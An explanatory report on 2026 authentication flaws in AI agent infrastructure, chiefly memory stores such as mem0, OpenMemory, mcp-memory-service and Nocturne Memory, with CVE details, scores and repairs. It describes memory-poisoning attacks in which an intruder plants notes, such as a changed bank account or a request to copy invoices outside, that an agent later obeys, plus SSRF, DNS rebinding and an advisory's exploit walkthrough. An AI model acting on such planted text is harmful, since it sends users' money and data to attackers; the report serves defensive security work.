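# Authentication failures in AI agent infrastructure: memory stores, LLM gateways and actor servers

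## The servers behind an AI agent and what authentication protects

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software does it. The model only produces text, so the agent depends on supporting servers for almost everything else. A memory store saves facts and notes for the agent and returns them in later sessions. A large language model (LLM) gateway holds the keys for model providers and forwards requests to them. An MCP server offers tools or data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools on other servers. The AI company Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), downloads of its software kits had passed 400 million a month by July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year.

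In 2026, security researchers found many supporting servers that accepted requests from anyone, accepted false credentials, or sent a user's token to a stranger. These are failures of authentication, the step where a server establishes who is making a request, or failures to protect the secrets that step relies on.

### One request, three servers

Suppose an employee at a small firm asks an office assistant to check whether a customer, Harlow, has paid its last invoice, and to post the answer in the sales team's Slack channel.

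The assistant first looks up its notes on Harlow. It sends the memory store a query and an API key, a secret string that the store's operator created for the assistant. The store compares the string with its list of keys and, if one matches, returns the notes under that account, which list a contact person, a complaint from March and the employee's preference for short answers. The store holds months of such notes about everyone who uses the assistant. In this example, it also holds a model provider's key, because it uses a model to condense conversations into notes.

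The assistant next needs a model to plan the work, so it sends the question and the notes to the LLM gateway. It authenticates with a virtual key, which the gateway issued and which works only there. LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works* explains that each virtual key in this open-source gateway has a database row listing the models the key may call. The gateway finds the row, checks the requested model against the list and forwards the request under the provider's real key, so it has to hold every provider key that the firm uses. In a sample configuration from mittwald's *End-to-end key management with LiteLLM*, one container receives the provider's key, the database login and the master key, all as plain settings. The master key is the administrator's credential, and LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes how an administrator uses it to create the other keys. A caller who presents it has administrator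 access and no list of permitted models, although budgets and some other checks still apply.

The model returns calls to an accounting tool and then a Slack tool, both on the same MCP server. This time the assistant presents an access token obtained with the employee's consent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client sends its token with every HTTP request, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server. To post in Slack, the MCP server then presents a second credential, which it holds on the employee's behalf. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this double role, in which the server checks tokens from the agent's side and acts as a client toward services such as GitHub or Slack. The protocol makes this whole arrangement optional, and 40.55% of the 7,973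 live remote servers identified in the study offered their tools with no authentication.

Some MCP servers don't use the network. The agent starts them on the user's machine and exchanges messages with them through standard input and output, a mode called stdio. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that such a server runs with the user's permissions and inherits the user's files and settings. However, a remote attacker has no address to connect to.

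### Proving identity and granting access

Authorization is the decision about what an identified caller may do, and it comes after authentication. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction, defining authentication as proving possession and control of something bound to an account, and authorization as deciding on access. The LiteLLM gateway does both. It authenticates a caller by recognizing a virtual key, and authorizes the call by checking whether that key may use the requested model. If the key belongs to a team, the model must be on both the key's and the team's lists of allowed models. A key whose list contains only one model therefore can't call any model if the team's list contains only a different one.

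HTTP's terms blur the distinction between authentication and authorization. The header that carries proof of identity is named "Authorization". Status code 401, "Unauthorized", means that the token is missing or invalid, which is an authentication failure. Status code 403, "Forbidden", means that the server accepted the token but the token's permissions do not cover the request.

A user name or account number in a request does not by itself prove who sent it, since anyone can type one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises servers to take the user's ID from the verified token and ignore any ID the client supplies. Likewise, a server should not treat a caller as the owner of a shopping cart or half-finished workflow just because the caller knows the handle used to retrieve it.

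Most of the secrets in the office example are bearer tokens. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Jones and Hardt (2012) define these as tokens that anyone holding the string can use exactly as any other holder could, with no further proof of identity. The client normally sends the token in the Authorization header, after the word "Bearer". Jones and Hardt discourage putting it in a web address because servers tend to log addresses, and MCP forbids it. An API key is usually a long-lived bearer token that a service issues to a program or an account. It suits a single program that an administrator sets up by hand, but it has no standard way for a user to log in and consent.

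OAuth fills that gap by letting one program act on another service without the user sharing a password. The main standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she handed over her password, the printing service would have to store it and would have access to her whole account until she changed it. With OAuth, she logs in and approves the request at an authorization server that the photo site trusts. That server gives the printing service an access token, a string that stands for specific permissions, called scopes, and a limited lifetime. A token with the scope "files:read" lets an agent open a document. If the agent then tries to change the document, the server can refuse and report that the "files:write" scope is missing.

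Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so it matters where the token is accepted. Audience restriction makes a token valid only at the service for which an authorization server issued it. This prevents an attack that Jones and Hardt call "token redirect", in which someone takes a token meant for one server and uses it at another that mistakenly accepts it. An MCP client must name its target server when it requests a token. The MCP server must reject tokens issued for other services, and it must not pass the client's token on to another service. A careless client can still send a token to the wrong host, but audience restriction limits what that host can do with it.

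### From listening address to handler

A web server waits for requests at a network address and port. When a request arrives, the server reads its method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something) and its path, such as /memories, and looks for the route that matches both. The route leads to a handler, the code that carries out the request, such as by reading the database or posting a message. An access check has to run before the handler does.

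Developers can attach the authentication check to each route separately, but if someone later adds a route and forgets the check, anyone can call that route. Developers can instead send every request through a shared layer, known as middleware, that performs the check. This layer usually exempts a few paths, such as the login page, and it must interpret paths exactly as the router does. If the middleware matches a path to the login page but the router matches the same path to an administrator's function, the function runs without authentication.

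Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the specification for MCP over a network, prohibits a similar mismatch. Clients repeat the tool's name in an HTTP header so that load balancers and gateways can sort requests without reading their bodies. A server that reads the body must reject the request if the header doesn't match it. Otherwise, a gateway could approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server ran a dangerous one named in the body.

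A check can also run as written and still admit everyone. Suppose the code compares the caller's key with the configured key only if a configured key exists. If nobody has set one, the server skips the comparison and handles the request. A server fails open when it allows a request even though a check is missing, misconfigured or ends in an error. A server that fails closed would reject the request, or refuse to start until an administrator had set a key. Empty settings often cause this problem, because a programmer has to decide whether empty means "nothing" or "everything". In LiteLLM, an empty model list on a key imposes no restriction at that level. This behavior is documented and other checks still apply, but an administrator who assumed the opposite would grant more access than intended.

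A server's listening address is the first thing that determines who can send it requests. If it listens on 127.0.0.1, a loopback address, only programs on the same machine can reach it directly. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces. The office network can then reach it, and so can the whole internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the port. Often a single startup option sets the address, as in the deployment instructions for Flask, a Python framework for web servers. Containers make the choice less visible because a program inside one usually has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to be useful, and a separate port setting then determines who outside can connect. Padilla notes that cloud platforms such as Vercel and Railway give a new MCP server a public host name and don't require a login. Any authentication check therefore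 has to come from the developer.

Model Context Protocol recommends that local servers listen on 127.0.0.1, but the user's browser can still reach them because it runs on the same machine, and it runs code from every website the user opens. The browser's same-origin policy prevents a script from one origin (a combination of scheme, host name and port) from reading responses from another. A server can relax this policy through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) by listing the origins whose scripts may read its responses. If a local server has no login and allows every origin, any page the user visits can send it requests and read the responses. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes such a setup in MCP Inspector, a debugging tool that accepted requests from any origin and required no credentials. Even strict CORS settings don't replace authentication. The browser still sends many simple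 requests when it blocks access to the response, which is enough to do harm if the request itself deletes a note, and programs outside a browser ignore CORS altogether.

Attackers can also use DNS rebinding to get around the browser's same-origin policy. A domain name first points to the attacker's server and a moment later to 127.0.0.1. Because the host name has not changed, the browser lets the attacker's script talk to the local server. An advisory in Mondoo's vulnerability database describes this attack on unauthenticated local servers built with FastMCP, a library for writing MCP servers. From version 1.23.0, the library turns on protection by default for servers on a loopback address. The MCP specification requires servers to check the Origin header, which shows where a script came from, and to answer an invalid one with a 403.

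Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is another way around the listening address. The attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses, so the request comes from inside the network. Tools that fetch web pages are natural candidates for this attack. Mohiuddin, in a draft on MCP security, cites public reports of MCP servers that passed a caller's URL straight to their HTTP client without checking where it led. Attackers often aim these requests at databases on the loopback address and at the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where a cloud machine can get its own credentials. The evidence for an SSRF flaw is often indirect. Padilla inferred one case from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the metadata service, but it doesn't show whether any credentials came back.

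### Why an open server matters more behind an agent

Without a login, the servers behind the office assistant expose their own data, as an ordinary web server would, and also the other services they hold credentials for. A stranger who gets past the gateway's check can run up the firm's bill with a model provider. A stranger who reaches the MCP server can use Slack without stealing the Slack token, because the server itself uses the token when it receives a request to the Slack tool.

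Padilla describes an MCP server as both a network service and an action interface. One standard request returns a catalog of every tool's name, plain-language description and parameters. The catalog is meant to help a model work out how to use the tools, but it is just as useful to an intruder. The potential harm depends on the tools. An intruder can do little with an open server that reports the weather, but can take control of the machine through one that runs shell commands.

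The model's context, the text it reads before deciding what to do next, includes what these servers return. Models can't reliably tell information from instructions in that text. A stranger who can write to the memory store could leave a note that Harlow's payments now go to a different bank account, and the assistant may act on it weeks later. Researchers call this attack memory poisoning. The intruder doesn't need access to the accounting system, because the assistant already has it.

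### How public records describe a flaw

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one software vulnerability. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies the type of mistake behind it. CWE-306 means missing authentication for a critical function. GCVE's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function*, a page in a public vulnerability database, showed 4,830 vulnerabilities of this type in October 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A flaw missing from the catalog may still have been exploited without CISA learning of it.

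The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The base score depends on a fixed set of criteria, including whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's help, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under these criteria, an open server that gives an attacker full control will almost automatically score 9.8. Scores also depend on the CVSS version. One missing login in a small event-management program scored 7.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4.0.

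None of the questions concerns the number of installations, so finding out how many servers are open requires a separate count. Two of the 2026 records under CWE-306 have identical answers to every question and the same score of 9.8. One is about a cloud service for the Eilik robot that let anyone switch the AI model in use. The vendor hosts that service, so a single repair covers every customer. The other is about firmware in Yarbo's robots that let any device on the same network control them without logging in. That flaw is in every robot that runs the affected version.

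## mem0: from open memory endpoints to login by default

mem0 is an open-source memory store from a company of the same name. It uses a language model to pick out facts worth keeping from conversations. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source packages, counted about 3 million downloads of mem0's Python package in one month. Between May and July 2026, seven CVE records described ways to misuse mem0's servers. Six of the flaws required no login, and the seventh required only an ordinary user's key.

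### A library and two servers

Mem0's *Open Source Overview* describes two ways to run the software. Developers can use it as a library in their own programs or run it as a self-hosted server that lets other programs add, search, change and delete memories over HTTP. The company also runs a cloud version, which the seven records don't cover.

OpenMemory is a different server in the same code repository. Morph's listing of the repository, *mem0*, shows "server" and "openmemory" as separate folders. OpenMemory gives MCP clients on one person's computer, such as the code editor Cursor, a shared memory and a dashboard. Mem0's *OpenMemory Easy Setup* presents it as private and secure because it runs locally. Users connect a client by adding a username of their choice to the end of the server's address, and the instructions don't mention a password.

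The two servers have separate code for handling requests, so adding a login to one does nothing for the other.

### An identifier that anyone can type

mem0 files each memory under a user_id, an agent_id or a run_id, which stand for a person, an agent and a single session. A sample chatbot in Mem0's introduction to the software shows how programs use them. For each message, the chatbot searches for memories with the current user's user_id and puts the three best matches into the model's instructions. Once the model has answered, the chatbot saves the conversation under the same user_id.

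This works well inside a single program, which has usually established who the user is through its own login page and fills in the user_id itself. A server receives the user_id in a request from somewhere else. If the server checks nothing else, any caller who writes "alice" gets Alice's memories. The user_id identifies which memories to fetch, but it is not evidence that the caller is Alice or has her permission to see them.

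Long random IDs would make guessing harder, but they would still be poor credentials. Programs treat an ID as ordinary data and copy it into logs, web addresses and other databases. If one leaks, the operator can't simply cancel it the way they could cancel an API key, because all of that user's memories are filed under it.

A server can solve this problem by taking the user_id from a verified token and ignoring any user_id the caller sends, as the MCP guidance recommends. Alternatively, it can accept any user_id, but only from callers it trusts to act for every user, such as a company's own chatbot. The second design is secure only if no untrusted caller holds a key.

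### May 2026: changing memories without a login

The first four records appeared on May 12, 2026 and concern version 1.0.0 of the self-hosted server. Each covers a different operation that the server let anyone perform. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026) covers creating memories, and its *CVE-2026-31240* (2026) covers changing existing ones. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists *CVE-2026-31244* (2026) for deleting a single memory and *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) for deleting memories in bulk. In a bulk deletion, the server erased the memories filed under whatever user, agent or session the caller named, so an attacker needed only the victim's user_id.

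All four attacks work over a network without an account, so their CVSS scores differ only because of the harm attributed to each. Changing a memory scores 7.5, and the two kinds of deletion score 6.5 each. Creating a memory scores lowest, at 5.3, because an extra entry does little damage to the store itself. The scores don't account for what an agent might do after reading a false memory.

Strangers could probably read memories as well as alter them, although none of the four scores includes a loss of confidentiality. According to Mem0's setup guide, earlier builds allowed open access whenever the operator had not set an administrator's key, ADMIN_API_KEY. The CVE records don't mention this setting and describe a server with no check at all.

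Mem0 had already begun to replace this design when the records appeared. *fix* (AAtomical, 2026), which a developer had proposed by May 13 to repair a different flaw, refers to per-user keys, login tokens and a switch for turning authentication off. GitLab's page on the flaw in changing memories still listed no solution on June 23, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the most important change.

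### Login by default

The newer self-hosted server requires a login unless the operator turns it off. Users log in to its dashboard with an email address and password and receive a JSON Web Token (JWT), a bearer token that contains information such as the user's identity, along with a signature the server computes from a secret. When a client sends the token back, the server checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered or forged the contents.

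Anyone who knows the signing secret can make a valid token for any user, so a default value shared by every installation would be as bad as having no login. Mem0's setup guide tells operators to generate their own secret, JWT_SECRET, and says the server won't start without one while authentication is on. Mem0's guide to the server's API instead says the server runs but answers login requests with an error. Under either description, nobody can log in if the operator forgets to set the secret. Previously, forgetting to set ADMIN_API_KEY left the server open to everyone.

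Programs authenticate with per-user API keys. The server shows each key once, at creation, and stores only its first few characters and a hash, a scrambled form that can't practically be reversed. A thief who copied the database would therefore not get working keys. Because each key belongs to one account, an operator can revoke it without disturbing other programs. The new server also logs requests.

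A few routes still work without a login, including the API documentation page. The route for creating the first administrator also has to be open, because no accounts exist yet. Whoever completes the setup first becomes the administrator, and registration then closes. An operator who puts a new server on the internet before finishing this step risks letting a stranger take control of it. Mem0 provides a command that creates the administrator during installation, which shortens the period in which this can happen.

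Operators can still restore the old behavior by setting AUTH_DISABLED to "true", which opens every protected route and makes the server log a warning each time it starts. Mem0 recommends this only for local development. The setting is as dangerous as the empty key was, but an operator now has to turn it on deliberately.

### What the change broke

If operators had left ADMIN_API_KEY empty, their upgraded servers answered every protected request with a 401. Agents that use these servers can neither recall earlier sessions nor save new ones. The server prints a large notice at startup when it detects this configuration, and Mem0 gives operators three ways to fix it.

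- **Set ADMIN_API_KEY** to a random value of at least 16 characters. Mem0 calls this the fastest option because programs that already send the key keep working.
- **Create an administrator account** in the setup wizard and move each program to its own key. Mem0 recommends this for teams.
- **Set AUTH_DISABLED to "true"**, for local development only.

The first option keeps out anyone without the key, but programs that never sent a key, because the server didn't require one, still need changing. ADMIN_API_KEY also gives administrator access, so if ten programs share it, any of them can change the server's settings or erase everyone's memories. The request log can't show which user took an action, because the key doesn't belong to an account.

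Docker's ordinary restart command doesn't reread the settings file, so an operator can add a key, restart the server and still see the same errors.

### June 2026: a valid key with too much power

Per-user keys limit what a program can do only if the server treats ordinary users and administrators differently, which mem0's server often didn't do at first. One of its routes changes the language model for the whole installation, along with the embedder, a model that turns text into numbers so that the store can search by meaning. AAtomical pointed out that this route checked whether the caller's token or key was valid but did not check the caller's role.

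Suppose a firm gives one key to its office assistant and another to a trainee who is testing a script. The trainee's script sends a request to switch the server to a different model. The server confirms that the key is valid and belongs to the trainee, so authentication succeeds. It then makes the change without checking whether the trainee is allowed to make it. This flaw, CVE-2026-49948, is a failure of authorization, so its record is labelled CWE-862 (missing authorization) instead of CWE-306 (missing authentication).

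An attacker with any valid key could use this route to replace the model provider's address with their own. The server would then send everyone's model and embedder traffic to the attacker, according to *Mem0 0.2.8 Missing Authorization via POST /configure Endpoint* by the security company VulnCheck. The server also saved the new address in its database, so the change survived a restart. mem0 gives the model whole conversations to extract facts from, so the attacker could read what other people were telling their agents. The attacker could also choose which "facts" mem0 stored, because their server would write the model's replies. VulnCheck scored the flaw 8.6 under CVSS 4.0.

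Project contributor kartik-mem0 (2026) made the repair in *fix(server): harden self-hosted server*, which was merged on June 5. Four days later, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-49948 Detail* (2026). The repair adds an administrator check after the key check. A caller with no valid key still gets a 401, and a caller with a valid key but no administrator role now gets a 403. Before the repair, any key holder could have wiped the entire store. The administrator check now also protects several other routes, including those that reset the server, delete memories in bulk and show the request log.

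This also broke working scripts that used an ordinary key to change settings or clear out old memories. They needed an administrator's key to work again.

After the repair, only administrators may list all memories at once, but kartik-mem0 left reads that name a user_id open to any authenticated caller, so the trainee's script could still request Alice's memories. This is reasonable if the only key holder is a chatbot that serves every customer, but a firm whose key holders shouldn't see each other's notes needs another layer to control which user_id each caller may use.

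Later releases of the library tightened the handling of these identifiers. According to Mem0's release notes, fixes in versions 2.0.13 and 2.0.16 stop a caller from using a separate metadata field to create a memory in another user's scope or move one there. Version 2.0.18 fixed a bug in PostgreSQL searches. When a filter contained the single word "alice" instead of a list of users, the code read the word letter by letter and looked for users named a, l, i, c and e. These fixes make the identifiers more reliable, but they don't verify who is using them.

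The June repair also closed a way to bypass the API. The server stores memories in a PostgreSQL database, which the standard installation had exposed outside its container with "postgres" as both user name and password. Anyone who could reach the port could have read the memories. kartik-mem0 linked this setup to a cryptomining campaign that had compromised more than 1,500 PostgreSQL servers, but did not report that any of them ran mem0. The installation now stops if the operator has not chosen a password. The port stays open because developers use it for debugging.

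Version numbers are a poor guide to which servers have these repairs. The June record covers mem0 "through 0.2.8", but Mem0's *SDK & Tools* (2026) shows that the Python package had reached 2.0.4 by May 27. An operator running 2.0.4 could easily conclude that the flaw was long gone. The number may come from mem0's command-line tool, which had reached 0.2.7 at about that time. The setup guide is no clearer, since it addresses people upgrading from "pre-1.x" in one place and from "1.x" in another. The safer test is whether the server's code includes the June 5 commit, ae7f406. (A commit is a recorded change to the code, identified by a string of letters and digits.)

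### July 2026: OpenMemory's open routes

The two July records concern OpenMemory, where the earlier work on logins had no effect. CVE Program's *mem0* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-59705, describes groups of routes registered without authentication middleware. Anyone could read, write and delete memories by supplying any user_id, and could also pause the memory service for all users. The flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, well above the May flaws, partly because its score, unlike theirs, includes read access.

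NVD's *CVE-2026-59706 Detail* describes the same omission on the routes that manage OpenMemory's settings. One route returned the keys for model providers, such as OpenAI, in plain text. Another let a caller change the address OpenMemory used to reach Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own hardware. An attacker could enter an internal address and use OpenMemory for server-side request forgery, for example against a cloud machine's metadata service. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 9.3 and 9.2 in *CVE-2026-59706* (2026).

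A provider key stolen from OpenMemory works from any computer, so shutting down OpenMemory doesn't stop the thief from using it. The owner has to revoke the key with the provider.

Both scores assume that the attacker can reach the server over a network. The danger is much smaller on a laptop that accepts connections only from its own programs. It is greatest for people who moved OpenMemory to a shared or cloud machine and relied on a username in the URL to keep each user's memories separate.

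### Whether Mem0 repaired OpenMemory

The records contradict each other on whether a fix exists. The CVE Program entry, which VulnCheck wrote, labels commit a3154d5 as the patch and lists only earlier code as affected. VulnCheck's own advisory, *mem0*, lists code up to and including that commit as affected, so by that account the commit can't be the patch. PT Security's *PT-2026-56280* (2026) reports no information about a fixed version.

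Other databases add little evidence about whether the commit is the repair. OSV's *CVE-2026-59705* (2026) also lists the commit as the repair, but OSV generated that entry from the official record. The entry does give a clue about timing, because its list of affected Python versions stops at 2.0.4. The next version came out on June 10, so the commit probably entered the code between May 27 and June 10, several weeks before the flaw became public on July 3. Mem0 may have repaired OpenMemory quietly before the announcement, or the commit may only mark the copy of the code in which George Chen, who reported the flaw, found it.

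Mem0's Python release notes, which run to version 2.2.1, don't list a repair to OpenMemory. This is weak evidence that it wasn't repaired, because they don't list the June repair to the self-hosted server either.

Signs that Mem0 has retired OpenMemory are also inconclusive. Mem0's GitHub page shows that the company has archived the OpenMemory browser extension and that a project named "openmemory" is now a tool for moving coding sessions between AI assistants, but neither is the server with the open routes. MemoryPlugin's *The OpenMemory alternative that's still shipping*, a competitor's sales page, describes that server as still alive. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Mem0 has either fixed or retired the server. People who run OpenMemory should assume that its routes are open until they have checked their own copy, and should keep it off any network they don't control.

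### Reports of exploitation

None of these sources reports an attack on a real mem0 or OpenMemory server. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) shows that CISA had found no exploitation of the bulk-deletion flaw from May. On July 8, CISA rated the open memory routes in OpenMemory "poc", meaning a public proof of concept existed but CISA knew of no active attacks. It also judged that attackers could automate the exploit. HOL, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, does not list the exposed configuration as exploited.

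CISA assessed OpenMemory one day after the record appeared, so the assessment would not cover later attacks. Attacks on an open memory store are also hard to notice, because a stranger's request looks the same as an agent's, and the self-hosted server had no built-in request log before login was added.

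## mcp-memory-service and Nocturne Memory: checks that did not cover every request

Unlike the mem0 servers that required no login, mcp-memory-service and Nocturne Memory both had working authentication code. People could still change memories without the right credentials, because the code did not check some requests and applied too lenient a check to others.

mcp-memory-service is an open-source memory store that several agents can share. The project's page on Python's package index, PyPI's *mcp-memory-service*, lists 76 endpoints (routes that other programs can call over HTTP), plus MCP access and a web dashboard. Operators can require an API key or an OAuth token. The server listens only on 127.0.0.1 by default, so its flaws matter most to teams that have opened it to a network in order to share memories.

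### Document routes without a check

Programs can save memories one at a time or upload a whole document, which the server also stores as memories. The two methods use separate groups of routes but write to the same store. The memory routes required credentials, but the document routes did not, even if the operator had set an API key or turned on OAuth. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2624* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-50027, and scores it 9.8 under CVSS 3.1.

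The advisory includes a six-step demonstration on a test server with an API key set, as it would be in a real deployment.

1. The tester asked for the stored memories without a key, and the server refused with a 401.
2. Acting as a legitimate user, the tester stored a memory with the key.
3. The tester used the key again to confirm that the memory was there.
4. Without the key, the tester uploaded a document. The server accepted it and returned an upload ID.
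5. Still without the key, the tester used a document route to delete everything with a particular tag. The server reported that it had deleted one memory.
6. The tester used the key to look for the memory from step 2, and it was gone.

The refusal in step 1 shows that the key was in force throughout. Step 5 deleted a memory that had never been part of a document, because the route searches the whole store for the tag. An attacker has to know or guess a tag, but tags are often ordinary words, such as "api" and "limits" in the sample code on PyPI.

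Reading was more restricted than deleting. An attacker could fetch the text of recently uploaded documents but needed an upload ID for each one. Another open route listed past uploads.

One installation described on PyPI puts a Cloudflare tunnel and a separate authentication gateway in front of the memory store. A gateway like this would have protected the document routes too, as long as all traffic had to pass through it.

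### How a route ends up without a check

The server uses FastAPI, a Python framework in which a route can name a function that must run before its handler. The route for storing a memory names a function that requires write access, but the file containing the document routes names no such function. FastAPI also lets developers attach a check to a whole group of routes, either where they define the group or where the main program adds it. According to OSV, neither place had a check.

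FastAPI accepts routes without an authentication check because some routes are meant to be public, so the server starts without a warning. Legitimate users don't notice the missing check because their uploads succeed whether or not the server verifies their key, so only a test that omits the key reveals the problem.

The project's release notes show how the gap survived several rounds of work on authentication. According to *github doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v7.0.0* on NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, authentication protected all API endpoints in the version that introduced OAuth. For that to remain true, the developers had to check each new route. *github doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v10.4.4*, also on NewReleases, records that they corrected a login bug in 44 routes across nine modules in February 2026. Such an edit can easily miss a route with no check at all, because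 that route has no faulty code to correct.

Two days later, version 10.7.1 came even closer to protecting the document routes. Users who had turned on API keys were getting 401 errors on several dashboard pages because the dashboard wasn't sending their credentials. MCP Memory Service's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the developers fixed those pages and added missing checks to eight other routes. They also made the dashboard send credentials with document uploads, but the server still didn't check them. The document routes stayed open until version 10.67.1. PyPI lists version 10.59.0 as the latest release on May 16, so the gap lasted at least three more months.

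NewReleases' *github doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v10.67.1* lists seven repaired routes. The advisory's table lists only six, but its proposed patch also covers the seventh, which reports upload progress. The patch adds a check to each route separately, so a route that reads can require less permission than one that deletes. However, developers will have to remember to add a check to each new document route, which would be unnecessary if the server denied access by default.

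OSV listed the flaw on July 13, and NVD's *CVE-2026-50027 Detail* (2026) appeared on August 14, so an operator who followed only the NVD would have learned of it a month later.

### One permission for every tool

CVE-2026-49291 let logged-in callers with read-only OAuth tokens store and delete memories in mcp-memory-service. The server enforced the read-only limit on its ordinary routes but not on its MCP endpoint. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2622* (2026) describes a test in which the ordinary route for storing a memory rejected a read-only token with a 403, but the MCP endpoint accepted the same token and stored the memory. A client could also use the token there to delete a memory if it knew the memory's content hash, a string that identifies it.

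On an ordinary route, the method and path show what the caller wants to do, so a developer can attach a check for the right scope. MCP clients send all their requests to one path and put the tool's name in the body. The developers had attached a single check to that path, which required only the read scope. Once a request passed, the code that ran the named tool didn't receive the caller's identity, so it couldn't check whether the caller had permission to use that tool.

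The server had identified the caller, so this was a failure of authorization. The flaw scores 8.1 under CVSS 3.1, and would score higher if the attacker did not need a valid token. The score also includes no loss of confidentiality, presumably because a read-only client is already allowed to read memories.

According to NewReleases' *github doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v10.65.3*, the repaired server keeps a list of tools that write and requires the write scope before running any of them. The developers also added four tests to catch the same mistake in future versions. If a developer forgets to add a new write tool to the list, a read-only client could probably call it. Version 10.0.0 renamed "store_memory" to "memory_store" but kept the old name working, so a check based on tool names has to cover both wherever both can reach the store.

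The sources differ on which older versions have the flaw. The release notes list 10.0.0 to 10.65.1, while OSV lists every version before 10.65.3. It is safer to assume that version 9 is affected if it uses OAuth. Version 10.65.3 still has the open document routes, so upgrading to it isn't enough.

### Why version 9.0.4 turned OAuth off

Version 7.0.0 added OAuth and turned it on by default. According to the release notes, existing users didn't need to do anything, but the server needs a signing key to issue OAuth tokens. Version 9.0.3 checked the OAuth settings as soon as Python loaded the configuration file. If there was no signing key, the check raised an error and the server didn't start. The project's update script failed for the same reason while installing dependencies.

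NewReleases' *github doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v9.0.4* describes two changes that got servers running again. The developers turned OAuth off by default and made errors in its settings non-fatal, so the server logs them and starts anyway. An operator who turns on OAuth but makes a mistake in the settings may therefore see a running server and assume the settings are correct.

This release came out no later than January 18, 2026, when version 9.0.5 fixed another OAuth bug. The route that issues tokens called the wrong function, so standard clients could get the user's approval but couldn't exchange it for a token.

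Anonymous access had a separate setting, which was also off by default, so turning OAuth off did not by itself open the server to everyone. With OAuth off, some servers even rejected valid API keys until the developers corrected the 44 routes in version 10.4.4.

That release also fixed a weakness in how the server compared API keys. The old code used an ordinary text comparison, which can stop at the first wrong character. A guess with a correct beginning then takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who measures response times could in principle work out the key one character at a time. The new comparison takes the same time wherever the first wrong character is.

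Operators who couldn't log in could easily get around the problem by allowing anonymous access. GitLab's *GHSA-g9rg-8vq5-mpwm* (2026) describes this as the simplest way to get the dashboard working without OAuth, and the project's quick-start instructions also use it. It is unknown how many operators left it on.

Anonymous access was risky even when the server listened only on 127.0.0.1, because mcp-memory-service also allowed requests from every web origin. Any website the user opened could read, change and delete all the memories. NewReleases' *github doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v10.25.1* reports that the server now allows only the dashboard's local addresses by default and logs a warning if an operator allows every origin.

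The project has since made part of its OAuth setup strict again. From version 10.59.0, operators can load the signing keys from files, and the server won't start if it can't read them.

### Nocturne Memory's empty token

Nocturne Memory, another open-source memory store for MCP agents, checked credentials in middleware instead of route by route. In versions before 2.4.1, the middleware let every request through if the operator left the API_TOKEN setting unset or empty, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44830 Detail* (2026).

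Nocturne Memory's Docker instructions recommended a token for public deployments but told operators to leave it unset for local use by one person, explaining that the system would then run without authentication. That would have been reasonable if other people couldn't reach the server, but by default it listened on 0.0.0.0 and accepted cross-origin requests from any website.

The table shows who could use the memory store under different combinations of the three settings.

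| API_TOKEN | Listening address | Web origins allowed | Who can read and change memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 0.0.0.0 | Any | Anyone with the token |
| Empty | 127.0.0.1 | Dashboard only | Programs on the same machine |
| Empty | 127.0.0.1 | Any | Programs on the same machine and websites the user opens |
| Empty | 0.0.0.0 | Any | All of these, plus other devices on the network |

People who followed the instructions for local use in Docker got the combination of settings that allowed the most access. That setup required no token, so only the listening address and the list of allowed origins could have kept out a neighbor's laptop or a malicious website, and the defaults removed both barriers. If a token had been required, those defaults would have done little harm, because neither the laptop nor the website would have had it.

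The flaw scores 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, based on an attacker on the same network, such as another guest on a café's Wi-Fi. But a cloud machine with these settings could have been open to the whole internet. NVD doesn't describe an attack through a website, but the CORS flaw in mcp-memory-service shows how one would work.

Nocturne Memory 2.4.1 does not start over HTTP without a token, according to NewReleases' *github Dataojitori/nocturne_memory 2.4.1*. Agents that use Nocturne through stdio don't need one. Other users who had left the token setting empty need to generate a token, save it in the server's settings and add it to each client. The release notes list no change to the listening address or the allowed origins, but both matter much less once every server on a network has a token.

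### Memories that load in every session

Nocturne's design shows how memory poisoning can last. The operator chooses a few core memories, which by default describe the agent, its user and their relationship. An agent loads all of them at once by reading an entry called "system://boot". The project recommends instructing the agent to read this entry first in every new session and to treat what it reads as its own words and experiences, not as reference material.

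Suppose a visitor on an office's Wi-Fi finds a Nocturne server running without a token. The visitor adds a sentence to the entry about the user, saying that the user wants every invoice copied to an outside address, and then disconnects. When the user starts a new session the next morning, the agent reads its core memories, and the sentence enters the model's context along with her real preferences. When she later asks the agent to send an invoice to a customer, it may also send a copy to the visitor's address, using an email account it already has permission to use.

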